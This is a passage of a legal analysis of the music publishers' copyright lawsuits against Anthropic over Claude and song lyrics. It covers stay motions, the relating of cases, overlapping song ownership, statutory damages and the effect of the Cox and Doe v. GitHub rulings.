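Anthropic's main argument for a stay was that the 2023 case would simplify the January one. The 2023 case would address whether training on lyrics is fair use, whether Anthropic is liable for lyrics that users get from Claude, and whether it broke the law on copyright management information. The answers would affect the claims over 20,517 songs in the January case, while the torrenting claims covered only 714. Without a stay, it argued, the parties might spend months investigating the ownership of thousands of songs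 for nothing. Anthropic also doubted that the publishers were in a hurry, because they had waited more than three and a half months to sue after their amendment was refused and had not asked for a preliminary injunction.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Stay* (2026), the publishers answered that the torrenting claims would remain whatever happened in the 2023 case, so the necessary discovery might as well begin. They said the 714 songs were only those they could identify from public information, and they expected to find more. They also said that the torrenting had happened four to five years earlier and that Anthropic's witnesses had already shown faded memories in depositions.

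The publishers' legal argument relied on *Landis v. North American* (1936), in which the Supreme Court held that if a stay might harm someone else, the party asking for it must show a "clear case of hardship". The Ninth Circuit has since ruled that the ordinary burden of defending a lawsuit does not meet that standard. Anthropic had already argued that this burden can count when the other side has no evidence of harm, so the outcome depended largely on whether delay and fading memories were harm enough.

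Anthropic also invoked the first-to-file rule, under which a court can pause a case because a similar one started earlier. The publishers did not answer this argument in their brief, but the rule fit poorly because, as the passage Anthropic quoted shows, it concerns an earlier case in another district court. Both of these cases were before Judge Lee.

The publishers had the stronger argument against a complete stay. Anthropic's argument for waiting for a fair use ruling made sense for the training claims, but it did not justify delaying claims that the ruling would not settle. Judge Lee refused to pause the case indefinitely.

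### How both sides changed position

The publishers accused Anthropic of singing "an entirely different tune". Anthropic opposed their amendment in 2025, saying that torrenting would require new discovery on issues "foreign to this case". A few months later, it wanted the torrenting claims to go before the same judge and then be put on hold until that case was finished.

The publishers had moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 they called the torrenting claims "closely related" to the existing ones. By February they were stressing how distinct the claims were, and in March they called them "entirely unrelated", partly echoing Anthropic's earlier argument.

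Anthropic's opposition to the amendment is consistent with its wish to relate the cases, largely because the legal tests differ. The amendment depended on the publishers' diligence, whereas Rule 3-12 is about the risks of having two judges. A claim can arrive too late to join a case and still be similar enough to belong before the same judge.

The two sides also disagreed about why Judge Lee had refused the amendment. The publishers wrote that she had accepted the argument that it would transform the case, but the remarks Anthropic quoted from the hearing concern only diligence.

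The stay request is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic said in 2025. The company acknowledged in its motion that the torrenting claims involved a new way of acquiring data and a new theory of infringement, yet it asked Judge Lee to pause them along with everything else. A request to pause only the training claims would have fitted its earlier position better. The publishers' phrase "entirely unrelated" is similarly hard to reconcile with the overlap in discovery that they had acknowledged seven weeks before.

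Anthropic emphasised shared songs in the BMG case and played them down in Round Hill's, even though the same test, Rule 3-12, governed both. The reason was probably tactical, as each side emphasised whichever similarities or differences helped its request. Judge Lee had good reason to look at the claims themselves rather than at how the parties described them.

### Applying the test to the Sony and Warner case

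Judge Lee has since related the Sony and Warner case too, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *round hill music v anthropic*, so she now has all five. No known filing shows Sony, Warner or Anthropic arguing the question. One may well exist, because under Rule 3-12 the decision follows a party's motion or a referral from another judge. Sony and Warner's lawyers also had a duty to raise the connection promptly, and they almost certainly knew of it, since the same firm leads both Concord cases. They addressed the complaint to the court's San Jose division, where Judge Lee sits, so they may have expected the case to reach her.

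Anthropic's only known comment on the overlap was to the press. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the suit "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and accused them of "recycling allegations". This criticism is also an argument for relating the cases, because Anthropic would struggle to persuade a judge that the suit concerns different events after dismissing it as a repeat of earlier ones.

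The suit fits the first part of the test well. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music name the same defendants as the January plaintiffs and describe the same downloads. They also cite Common Crawl, The Pile, the Newspaper tool and the weaknesses of Claude's guardrails. The plaintiffs are new and most of the songs probably are too, so the match on property is looser. Anthropic's argument that compositions are the same type of property would apply here as it did to Round Hill.

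Two judges could reach conflicting results on the claim over copyright notices. Sony and Warner allege, based on filings in the 2023 case, that in June 2021 Mann and another founder, Jared Kaplan, rejected an extraction tool called jusText because it left too much "useless junk" on the page, including copyright notices. One judge could read the founders' messages as evidence that Anthropic wanted to hide infringement, while another could read them as engineers discussing how to clean up data. The judges could also disagree about whether Amodei's approval of the LibGen download makes him personally liable, a question the January case also raises.

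Most of Round Hill's objections would not help someone argue against having Judge Lee hear this suit. Sony and Warner have no known companion suit over the same songs that would be a better match, and the January case was still at an early stage when they sued. The link to *Bartz* is harder to dismiss, because so much of their torrenting evidence comes from that case. But the authors' claims in *Bartz* have settled, and the judge now in charge of it had shown little interest in taking on related suits.

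Shared ownership is another reason for a single judge. Sony and Warner say they own only part of some songs, so the other owners could be plaintiffs in one of the earlier cases. Anthropic had already raised the possibility of ownership disputes between the BMG and Concord plaintiffs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026). If two groups of publishers claim damages for the same song, a judge with both cases can more easily work out what each is entitled to.

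## Whether the suits cover the same songs

The suits share songs, though the full extent of the overlap is unknown. The 2023 and January 2026 cases have 145 songs in common, and Anthropic has said that every song in BMG's suit appears in at least one of those cases. Sony and Warner own parts of at least a few songs that other publishers are suing over, and there could be thousands more. The overlap matters mostly for damages, because copyright law allows one statutory award per song in each suit but does not clearly prevent a second award when another part-owner sues separately.

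### How two publishers can own the same song

Many songs have several writers, who often sign with different publishers. US law normally treats co-writers as joint owners of the whole song, so a publisher that acquires one writer's rights gets a percentage of the song rather than particular verses. Universal and Sony can therefore both correctly list the same song in their complaints.

"Uptown Funk" is an extreme example. It originally had six credited writers, including Mark Ronson and Bruno Mars. In 2015 it gained five more, the writers of a Gap Band song it resembled, who reportedly received a 17% share between them. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say they own "Uptown Funk" only "in part", and their evidence about it comes from the 2023 case. The publishers in that case were mainly gathering evidence about their own lyrics, so the song is probably among the 499 songs in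 that case.

"Eye of the Tiger" has two writers, Frankie Sullivan and Jim Peterik of the band Survivor. The January plaintiffs name it among 714 songs they accuse Anthropic of torrenting, and Sony and Warner name it in the opening paragraph of their complaint. Neither group states its share of the song in those passages. If Sony and Warner's torrenting claim also covers the song, Anthropic could face claims in two cases over the same songbook download.

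"California Gurls" may be in three of the suits. The January plaintiffs list it as torrented, and Sony and Warner's evidence about it also comes from the 2023 case.

A song with one writer can also have more than one owner. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports that Suno has said BMG and a company called Music Services own Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". BMG says in its complaint that it owns or controls its songs "in whole or in part", and the January plaintiffs and Sony and Warner use much the same wording in theirs.

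### Counting the songs in the earlier cases

In August, Anthropic said the 2023, January and BMG cases involve 22,223 works. That figure is the four lists' totals added together, and it counts many songs twice.

In February, Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs gave a more careful count of the January case, saying it covered 20,662 different songs, although their two lists add up to 21,231. Of the 714 songs on the torrenting list, 145 are also in the 2023 case. The other 569 must also be on the longer list, which concerns training and outputs, because the two totals differ by 569.

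Anthropic itself argued that the "approximately 500" BMG songs "are also at issue in Concord I or Concord II", in a filing that Round Hill Music (2026) quoted. Judge Lee cited the same filing in April, in *Concord Music v. Anthropic Stay Order* (2026), when she found that the three cases raised overlapping issues.

| List | Songs on the list | Songs not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 case | 499 | 499 |
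| January case, training and outputs | 20,517 | 20,517 |
| January case, torrenting | 714 | 0 |
| BMG case | 493 | 0, if Anthropic's statement is exact |
| **Total** | **22,223** | **21,016** |

Anthropic's August figure is therefore too high by up to 1,207, or about 6%. The error did not affect Anthropic's argument that Round Hill's 500 songs were distinct from all of these.

The duplicates matter more for a claim Anthropic made in its March reply brief on the stay. Anthropic (2026) said that torrenting concerned "just 3%" of the works in the January case, and that the 2023 case could shape or eliminate the claims on the other 97%. The percentage is about right, but every song on the torrenting list is also the subject of a training claim, in either the January case or the 2023 case. If Anthropic wins on fair use, the publishers could still seek damages for the torrenting of those songs.

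BMG's list is also a reason to doubt that rival publishers' catalogues are mostly separate. If all 493 of its songs appear in the Concord cases, Sony and Warner could share a large part of their list with Universal too. But BMG may have chosen its songs because evidence about them already existed, so its overlap rate is a poor guide to the overlap in a list of tens of thousands.

### What the BMG and Concord merger changes

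BMG and Concord announced their merger on 28 April 2026 and completed it on 1 September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The BMG and Concord merger is complete* (2026). Bertelsmann, BMG's German parent, owns about 67% of the combined company, and affiliates of Great Mountain Partners own the rest. Round Hill told Judge Lee on 28 August, before the merger was complete, that the two had already merged. Judge Lee had related the BMG case to the others by 24 April, four days before the merger was announced.

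The merger puts two sets of plaintiffs under common ownership. Where BMG and Concord each own part of a song, they now have little reason to fight over the damages, and Anthropic can argue more forcefully that one corporate group should not collect twice. BMG and Concord could also settle together.

But the merger does not combine the lawsuits or automatically transfer any copyrights. The new group's publishing division is to be called BMG Publishing, according to Business Wire, but BMG Rights Management and Concord Music Group can remain separate companies with separate claims. The merger also does not affect Universal, which accounts for 16 of the 19 plaintiffs in the January case, so a song that BMG shares with Universal still has two owners with competing interests.

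### The possible damages

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets ordinary statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum can rise to $150,000 only if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

The single award for each work covers all the infringements "involved in the action", so each lawsuit would produce only one award for a song even if Anthropic torrented it, trained on it and reproduced it. Suing Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann alongside Anthropic would not triple the award for torrenting a song if all three are jointly liable.

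| Songs | Number | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January case, both lists added together | 21,231 | $15.9 million | $637 million | $3.18 billion |
| January case, without duplicates | 20,662 | $15.5 million | $620 million | $3.10 billion |
| January case, torrenting list only | 714 | $0.5 million | $21 million | $107 million |
| Sony and Warner case, for every 10,000 songs | 10,000 | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

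Removing the duplicates lowers the maximum by about $85 million, a small amount compared with the gap between the minimum and the maximum. The November ruling could have a much larger effect, because the maximum in the January case would fall to about $107 million if the ruling leaves only the torrenting claims and the publishers cannot revive the rest.

Anthropic could try to reduce the number of awards further by arguing that a songbook with 40 songs should produce one award instead of 40, because Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The publishers can respond that they license the songs individually. That is a good answer because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has tended to ask whether each item has economic value of its own.

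Statutory damages for Sony and Warner can't be calculated exactly because they give no total number of songs in the body of the complaint. They say that one list contains "tens of thousands" of songs and that the torrenting list covers "hundreds or more". They call both lists "non-exhaustive" and intend to expand them. The lists may also overlap, as they do in the January case. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the maximum would be at least $3 billion and the ordinary minimum at least $15 million.

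Registration dates could reduce these sums. A publisher generally cannot get statutory damages if the infringement began before it registered the song, unless it registered within three months of publication. Sony and Warner say that all the listed songs are registered, but not when. The dates should matter little for old hits and more for recent songs.

The claims over copyright management information would add to the total. Those damages start at $2,500 for each violation, which is more than the minimum for infringement. One violation for each of 20,000 songs would come to at least $50 million. But the publishers would first have to prove what Anthropic knew and intended.

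### Whether each co-owner can win a full award

If Universal and Sony sued together over "Eye of the Tiger", they would have to share one award of statutory damages. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act explained that the limits on such awards increase with the number of works, not the number of owners. The rule is less clear when the owners sue separately, because the statute applies its limits to the infringements in "the action".

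Sony could therefore argue for a full award in its own case whatever Universal wins. It has its own right to sue, and nothing in section 504(c) expressly reduces an award because another owner sued first. Anthropic would answer that two awards of $150,000 for one song would defeat Congress's per-work limit, and that the total should not depend on whether the owners sued together.

Anthropic has some support in older case law. In *Edward B. Marks Music v. Jerry Vogel Music* (1944), the federal appeals court in New York let a part-owner of a song sue alone but limited that owner to its own share of the damages. The decision does not bind Judge Lee and predates the current Copyright Act. The Ninth Circuit appears to have issued no controlling ruling on whether co-owners in separate cases can each collect a full statutory award.

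The most sensible outcome would be to divide one award by ownership share, or at least to consider the first award when setting the second. The wide range of permitted awards leaves room for this. But either side can insist that a jury set the amount, as the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), and two juries might not coordinate their awards. For the 493 BMG songs alone, a second full set of maximum awards would cost Anthropic about $74 million.

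The 145 songs in both the 2023 and January cases raise a different problem because the same publisher groups are suing twice, first over training and outputs and then over torrenting. A second maximum award for each song would add almost $22 million. The publishers have a stronger argument for two awards here because the alleged acts are different and the publishers tried to bring all the claims in one case. Anthropic opposed that, which weakens any objection it makes to there being two cases.

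Consolidation would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Hall v. Hall* (2018), the Supreme Court held that consolidated cases keep their separate identities, at least for the purpose of deciding whether one of them can be appealed. A publisher could therefore still argue that each case remains a separate "action".

The authors' settlement in *Bartz* avoided the issue by paying per book. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) describes a proposed even split between author and publisher for most books with several claimants, though a claimant could reject the split and ask for an individual decision. A settlement with the music publishers could likewise pay per song, but dividing each payment would be harder for a song with eleven writers.

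### Notice, joinder and proof of ownership

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act lets a judge involve a song's co-owners before any award. The judge can order a plaintiff to notify anyone who claims an interest in the song, and must do so if the decision is likely to affect that interest. The judge can also require co-owners to join the case, and must let them intervene if they ask.

This gives Sony and Warner a much stronger right to enter the January case than the general test for intervention would, but only for the songs they share with Universal. They would probably have needed a separate suit anyway for the rest of their catalogues. Formal notice would achieve little now, since their complaint already cites both Concord cases. A list of the shared songs and each publisher's percentage would be more useful, and Judge Lee could order one without forcing anyone to join another case.

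Such a list might also expose weak claims. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020) that a company with licences from only some of a song's owners did not hold an exclusive right and could not sue. Sony and Warner say they "own or exclusively license" their songs. The ruling should not be a problem for songs in which they own a share outright, but Anthropic could challenge their right to sue over songs for which they hold only a licence from one co-owner.

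### Settlements and licences for shared songs

A settlement with one co-owner would not end the other's claim over past copying. The appeals court in New York held in *Davis v. Blige* (2007) that a co-owner cannot use a retroactive licence to release another co-owner's claims. If California courts follow that ruling, Anthropic could settle with Universal over "Eye of the Tiger" and still face Sony's claim over the same download.

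For future use, however, one co-owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' consent, provided it shares the proceeds. A licence from Universal might protect Anthropic when it trains later models on a song that Sony partly owns. But publishers' contracts may limit them to licensing their own shares, so Anthropic would need to check each song.

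## Whether the suits allege the same acts

All five suits accuse Anthropic of training Claude on lyrics, reproducing them in Claude's answers and stripping out copyright notices. The Sony and Warner suit makes almost all the same allegations as the January 2026 case, including the torrenting and the claims against two founders. It also covers the older Claude models at issue in the 2023 case, so in substance it combines those two suits, both brought by Universal, Concord and ABKCO.

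The 4 November ruling in the January case probably removed at most three claims: the one over Claude's answers, the one over copyright notices, and one of the two against Dario Amodei. Sony and Warner make all three claims too. They have better evidence about Claude's answers than the January plaintiffs, but their claims over the notices and against Amodei have much the same weaknesses.

### The five complaints compared

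| Alleged act | 2023 case | January 2026 case | BMG case | Round Hill case | Sony and Warner case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrenting | No (amendment refused) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scraping websites or using scraped datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scanning bought books | None known | Yes | None known | None known | Yes |
| Training Claude on lyrics | Yes, early models | Yes, newer models | Yes | Yes | Yes, all models |
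| Lyrics in Claude's answers | Yes | Yes, but probably dismissed for now | Yes, partly under challenge | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of CMI | Yes | Yes, but possibly dismissed for now | Yes, under challenge | Yes | Yes |
| Liability of founders | No | Amodei and Mann | No | No | Amodei and Mann |

In their original complaint, the January plaintiffs, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, accused Anthropic of scanning physical books to copy their contents. They have since filed a second amended complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide. Nothing in Anthropic's August motion indicates that they have dropped the scanning allegation.

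BMG and Round Hill both mention torrented books but sue only Anthropic. The two suits that name founders as defendants share a lead law firm, and both rely on evidence from *Bartz* about who approved the downloads.

The training claims overlap less than they appear to in the table, because the suits cover different models. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued over early versions of Claude in 2023 and over later ones, such as Claude 4.5 Opus, in January 2026. Sony and Warner had never sued Anthropic before, so they could claim for every public model from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A ruling on how Anthropic trained one model might not settle the claims about another.

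The music holdings company that had sued by late October also alleges piracy and removal of CMI, according to Law360.

### What Sony and Warner copied and what they added

The Sony and Warner complaint and the original January complaint are both 48 pages long, and some of their sentences are nearly identical. Both allege that each pirated work was "likely shared thousands if not tens of thousands of times". Both attach a short list of torrented songs as Exhibit A and a much longer list for training and outputs as Exhibit B. These similarities support Anthropic's jibe about "recycling allegations", but two groups of publishers complaining about the same downloads would probably describe them in similar terms.

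The most important addition may be an alleged link between the pirated books and the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Anthropic denies training its commercial models on books from LibGen or PiLiMi. The January plaintiffs originally answered that any such use was irrelevant, because the torrenting was unlawful regardless of how the books were later used. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music make that argument too, but they also allege that at least one commercial Claude model was trained on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another AI model, and that this other model was trained on the pirated books. They further allege that a model trained on pirated text provided feedback during a commercial model's training.

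If Sony and Warner can prove this, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that the torrenting was a separate episode and that the resulting library went unused. But the link is indirect, because a songbook could have been among millions of books that shaped one model without leaving any trace of its lyrics in the next model.

The new complaint also has more detail about how Anthropic scanned books it had bought. Sony and Warner quote a 2024 planning document, unsealed in *Bartz*, in which Anthropic staff wrote: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." That suggests Anthropic expected criticism, but it is weak evidence that staff thought the scanning was illegal. Judge Alsup found in *Bartz* that scanning the purchased books was fair use.

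In their original January complaint, Universal, Concord and ABKCO also accused Anthropic of being responsible for infringement by Claude's users, a claim that Sony and Warner Chappell do not make.

### What Sony and Warner must prove

In Count I, Sony and Warner accuse Anthropic, Amodei and Mann of direct infringement by torrenting. They must prove that they own the songs and that each defendant copied or distributed them. The downloading should be the easier part to prove, since Judge Alsup has already described it in detail.

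Sony and Warner still have to connect the downloads to particular songs. They rely on catalogues of the two libraries, which list books by title, author and ISBN. These should work well as evidence because, before torrenting PiLiMi, Anthropic's engineers compared its seven million books with the five million they already had from LibGen, and took only the two million that were missing. A songbook in the PiLiMi catalogue should therefore have reached Anthropic in one download or the other. Which download it came from matters for the founders, because Mann torrented LibGen himself but other employees torrented PiLiMi.

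The uploading will be harder to prove than the downloading. Sony and Warner infer it from how BitTorrent works, but a user can limit uploads, and the publishers cite no record of which parts of which songbooks Anthropic sent to other people. Mann showed colleagues a screenshot of his torrenting, which could help the publishers if it includes upload figures. If the evidence of uploading falls short, the claim over downloading can still succeed.

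Count II is a claim of contributory infringement against Amodei and Mann alone. Sony and Warner must show that someone else infringed and that the founders knew about it and intentionally brought it about. The publishers allege that the founders "expressly directed, approved, controlled, and intentionally induced" the torrenting.

The evidence against Amodei is stronger for LibGen than for PiLiMi. Mann has admitted that Amodei approved the LibGen download, and Sony and Warner say that Anthropic's policy required Amodei's approval for new datasets. They cite no similar admission about PiLiMi. Mann's role in PiLiMi is clearer than Amodei's, because he sent colleagues the link with the message "just in time!" But sharing a link is weaker evidence than an order to download, so Sony and Warner will need more to prove that Mann directed the work.

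The parties may also dispute what the founders knew about the law. Mann testified that he had discussed the legality of torrenting LibGen with Anthropic's lawyers, but would not say under oath whether it was "exactly lawful or not". According to the complaint, Anthropic's archive team had called LibGen a "blatant violation of copyright". These statements would help Sony and Warner show wilfulness, which raises the maximum damages.

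Count III accuses Anthropic alone of direct infringement in seven ways:

- scraping lyrics from websites;
- downloading datasets that contain them;
- scanning books;
- training models;
- generating exact or nearly exact lyrics;
- generating lyrics that compete with the originals;
- generating derivative works, including lyrics "in the style of" particular songwriters.

For the first four, the main dispute is likely to be fair use. Sony and Warner say that Anthropic scraped lyrics from MusixMatch and LyricFind, two licensed lyrics services, in breach of the sites' terms. Breaking a website's terms is not in itself copyright infringement, but it could weaken any argument that Anthropic had permission to copy the lyrics.

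The allegations about competing lyrics and style are the weakest part of the count. Copyright protects a songwriter's words but not a style or a share of the market. A Claude lyric that sounds like Taylor Swift infringes only if it copies protected parts of her songs. Such lyrics are more useful to Sony and Warner as evidence of market harm when they argue against fair use.

In Count IV, Sony and Warner Chappell accuse Anthropic of removing copyright management information from lyrics, or of distributing lyrics it knew had been stripped of that information. They must also prove double scienter, the two states of mind such claims require. Nineteen days after they sued, the Ninth Circuit made this kind of claim considerably harder to win.

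### Cox v. Sony and the claims over Claude's users

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating songs, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed liability for contributory infringement, ruling that a service provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

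The publishers in the 2023 case relied heavily on allegations about what Anthropic knew. Judge Lee dismissed their contributory infringement claim in March 2025 because they had not specifically alleged that users infringed or that Anthropic knew about it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). She let a revised version proceed that October. By then the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to produce lyrics and benefited financially, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). After *Cox*, that kind of knowledge would no longer have been enough for contributory infringement.

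On 20 April, less than four weeks after *Cox*, Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) dropped the contributory and vicarious infringement claims from the 2023 case. "With prejudice" means that the publishers cannot bring those claims again. They had told Anthropic the day before, while the two sides were discussing Anthropic's planned motion for summary judgment. Anthropic declined to sign an agreement to the dismissal, and the publishers said they would ask the judge for permission to amend their complaint if it kept refusing.

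The publishers very likely dropped the contributory claim because of the *Cox* ruling, though their notice gives no reason and does not mention the case. Their lawyers at Oppenheim + Zebrak knew the ruling well because the firm had also represented the music companies in *Cox*. The plaintiffs in that case included publishers owned by Sony and Warner.

*Cox* is a weaker explanation for why the publishers dropped the vicarious claim. Vicarious infringement depends on whether a company could control the infringement and profited directly from it, regardless of what the company knew or intended. A lower court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox in 2024, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it. The publishers may have dropped their own claim because they would have had to prove that users themselves infringed, and someone who asks Claude for a lyric to read at home might have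 a fair use defence. They were also already suing Anthropic directly over the same answers. When they asked for summary judgment on 23 March, two days before *Cox*, they did so only on direct infringement.

The January plaintiffs also appear to have dropped a claim over users' infringement. AI Musicpreneur reports that publishers including Concord dropped a vicarious claim without prejudice and filed an amended complaint, and links this to *Cox*. The report probably refers to the January case, because the notice in the 2023 case covered two claims and was with prejudice. Anthropic's August motion is consistent with this, since it did not challenge any claim over users' infringement.

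*Cox* does not block the contributory claim against the founders. The Court addressed companies that offer a service to the public and know that some customers misuse it. Sony and Warner allege that Amodei and Mann told or encouraged specific employees to download specific pirate libraries, which is close to the plainest form of inducement.

Dropping the claims over users carries a risk, however. In September, Anthropic argued in the 2023 case that users, not Anthropic, supply the "volitional conduct" (the act that directly causes the copying) behind any lyric Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). If Judge Lee agrees, the publishers' direct claim over Claude's answers will fail, and they will have no claim over users to fall back on in that case.

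Sony and Warner's complaint has the same gap, but the dismissal in the 2023 case does not bind them, so they could ask to add a claim. Two of their existing allegations might support one. They cite a public dataset that Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude, in which a reviewer preferred an answer with the correct lyrics to "Hallelujah" over one with inaccurate lyrics. They also say that Anthropic suggested song-related tasks to the workers who tested the model. Anthropic would reply that it has since added guardrails and that most uses of Claude have nothing to do with lyrics. Under *Cox*, Anthropic would probably have the stronger argument.

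### The August motions in the January case

On 3 August Anthropic and Amodei each asked Judge Lee to dismiss parts of the January case. Anthropic challenged the claim over Claude's answers and the CMI claim. It said the publishers had sued over more than 20,000 songs without giving "even a single example" of an infringing answer, according to Music Business Worldwide. It asked for the claim over answers to be dismissed permanently, arguing that the publishers had had years and several versions of their complaint to find an example.

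Amodei's lawyers challenged only the direct infringement claim against him. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss* (2026), they argued that the publishers allege "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself" and that these allegations amount at most to contributory infringement. On 31 August the publishers replied that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorises or directs the copying.

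Both sides had a reasonable legal basis. The Ninth Circuit generally requires volitional conduct for direct infringement, which helps Amodei. But courts also hold company officers personally liable for wrongs they authorise or direct, even if someone else carries them out. The disagreement matters little in practice while the contributory claim remains, because that claim can lead to the same damages.

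Mann filed an answer instead of joining the motion, which makes sense because Judge Alsup had found that Mann himself downloaded LibGen.

### What the November ruling probably dismissed

The judge ruled on 4 November, the day set for the hearing. Neither defendant had challenged the torrenting claim against Anthropic or the training claim, so both claims probably survived, although the headline of Law360's report could suggest that the judge dismissed the whole case.

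Amodei had challenged only the direct infringement claim against him, so a ruling in his favour almost certainly means the court rejected that claim. Anthropic had challenged two claims. The report describes claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, which best fits the claim over Claude's answers, but the CMI claim also covers many songs, and the court may have rejected it too.

| Claim in the January case | Challenged in August? | Likely position after 4 November | Matching Sony and Warner count |
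|---|---|---|---|
| Torrenting, against Anthropic | No | Continues | Count I |
| Direct infringement by torrenting, against Amodei | Yes | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Count I |
| Direct infringement by torrenting, against Mann | No | Continues | Count I |
| Contributory infringement, against the founders | No | Continues | Count II |
| Training Claude on lyrics | No | Continues | Count III |
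| Lyrics in Claude's answers | Yes | Probably dismissed, with leave to amend | Count III |
| Removal of CMI | Yes | Possibly dismissed, with leave to amend | Count IV |

If this reading is right, the ruling did little to reduce the possible damages for infringement. The training claim covers the same songs as the claim over Claude's answers, and each song can bring only one statutory award. The publishers could also amend the claims they lost, although they are not known to have filed an amended complaint since the ruling.

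Anthropic's likely reasons for winning on Claude's answers would be weaker against Sony and Warner, because they can point to six songs from the 2023 case that they partly own and that Claude reproduced for users. The January plaintiffs probably could not use evidence from that case as easily, since their new case is mostly about other songs.

Even so, Sony and Warner give only six examples of Claude's answers for a claim over tens of thousands of songs, and they do not say which version of Claude produced them. Anthropic has already used a similar weakness in the BMG case to seek dismissal of the claim over Claude's answers for every model released after October 2023. BMG also has six examples, all from an investigator's 2023 declaration, and has itself said that later models have stronger guardrails, according to PayAuthors.

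Sony and Warner allege that users can get around the guardrails by rewording their requests, and they cite a January 2026 study in which researchers extracted books from commercial AI models. The study makes it more plausible that newer models can still reproduce lyrics, but it is about books. An example of a recent Claude model reproducing one of their songs would be much more persuasive.

The direct claim against Amodei looks vulnerable too. Sony and Warner accuse him of "participation" in the LibGen download, but the facts they allege are that he discussed and approved it, not that he downloaded any files. The same reasoning could narrow the direct claim against Mann, because Sony and Warner say other employees torrented PiLiMi. Mann would still face a direct claim over LibGen and a contributory claim over PiLiMi.

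Neither Anthropic nor the founders are known to have responded in court to the Sony and Warner complaint. Their August motions are the best guide to what they will argue, and a ruling in their favour gives them strong reason to repeat those arguments.

### Doe v. GitHub and the CMI claims

In *Doe v. GitHub* (2026), programmers accused the makers of an AI coding assistant of removing CMI from their code. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of those claims on 16 September. According to PayAuthors, the court treated a language model's answers as new works, from which no CMI had been removed. Judge Lee has to follow the ruling. Anthropic brought it to her attention in the 2023 case on 17 September, and relied on it in October in asking her to dismiss BMG's CMI claim.

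The ruling seriously weakens the part of Count IV in which Sony and Warner argue that Claude removes copyright management information whenever it reproduces a lyric without the title, songwriter or copyright notice. They could reply that a word-for-word copy of "Uptown Funk" is hardly a new work. But that may not be enough, because Claude generates an answer from what it learned in training rather than deleting the credits from a complete lyric page.

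Their allegations about training data are stronger because they describe credits actually being removed. Sony and Warner say that Anthropic copied web pages that showed lyrics with their credits, then ran the pages through software that cut the credits out. In one message, Mann and Kaplan were dissatisfied that jusText, a tool they rejected, had left an owner's name and "© 2019" at the foot of a page. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Lee accepted in October 2025 that the publishers in the 2023 case had plausibly alleged that Anthropic chose software that removed copyright management information. *GitHub* concerned what a model produces, so it does not obviously undo that part of her ruling.

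Anthropic raised other objections to the training theory in the January case. It argued that the law forbids removing CMI only from a complete copyrighted work, which here means words and music together, and that the publishers never alleged it had complete compositions. Sony and Warner can respond by pointing to the songbooks and sheet music they say Anthropic torrented and scanned.

But the facts they plead do not fit together well. The software they describe cleans web pages, where Anthropic found lyrics without music. They say the torrented songbooks contained both the music and the CMI, which undermines their claim that Anthropic removed CMI "in the process of torrenting". To address this, they allege that Anthropic strips out any remaining CMI when it converts text into a form that a model can process. They give little detail to support this allegation, and it may not satisfy Judge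 Lee.

The claim over ready-made datasets has a different problem. Sony and Warner say that The Pile's creators removed CMI before Anthropic downloaded the dataset. Because Anthropic did not remove it, Sony and Warner must show that Anthropic distributed the lyrics knowing that the CMI was missing. Copying a dataset onto one's own servers does not look like distribution in the ordinary sense. If they argue instead that Claude's answers distributed the lyrics, *GitHub* is again an obstacle.

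Even if Sony and Warner prove that Anthropic removed copyright notices, its intent will be disputed. They say Anthropic knew that Claude would otherwise print the notices beside lyrics and reveal their source. The messages about jusText contain nothing about hiding infringement, so they are at least as consistent with a routine clean-up of repetitive web footers. But Sony and Warner do not have to prove that concealment was the main purpose.

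## Whether a ruling in the 2023 case would decide the others

Judge Lee's fair use ruling in the 2023 case will bind Anthropic and the publishers that brought the case, but not Sony or Warner. If Anthropic loses an issue, Sony and Warner can ask her to treat it as settled against the company. If Anthropic wins an issue, Sony and Warner can argue it again, but before the same judge, who would need a good reason to change her mind. She is not known to have ruled since the October hearings.

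### The motions of March and April 2026

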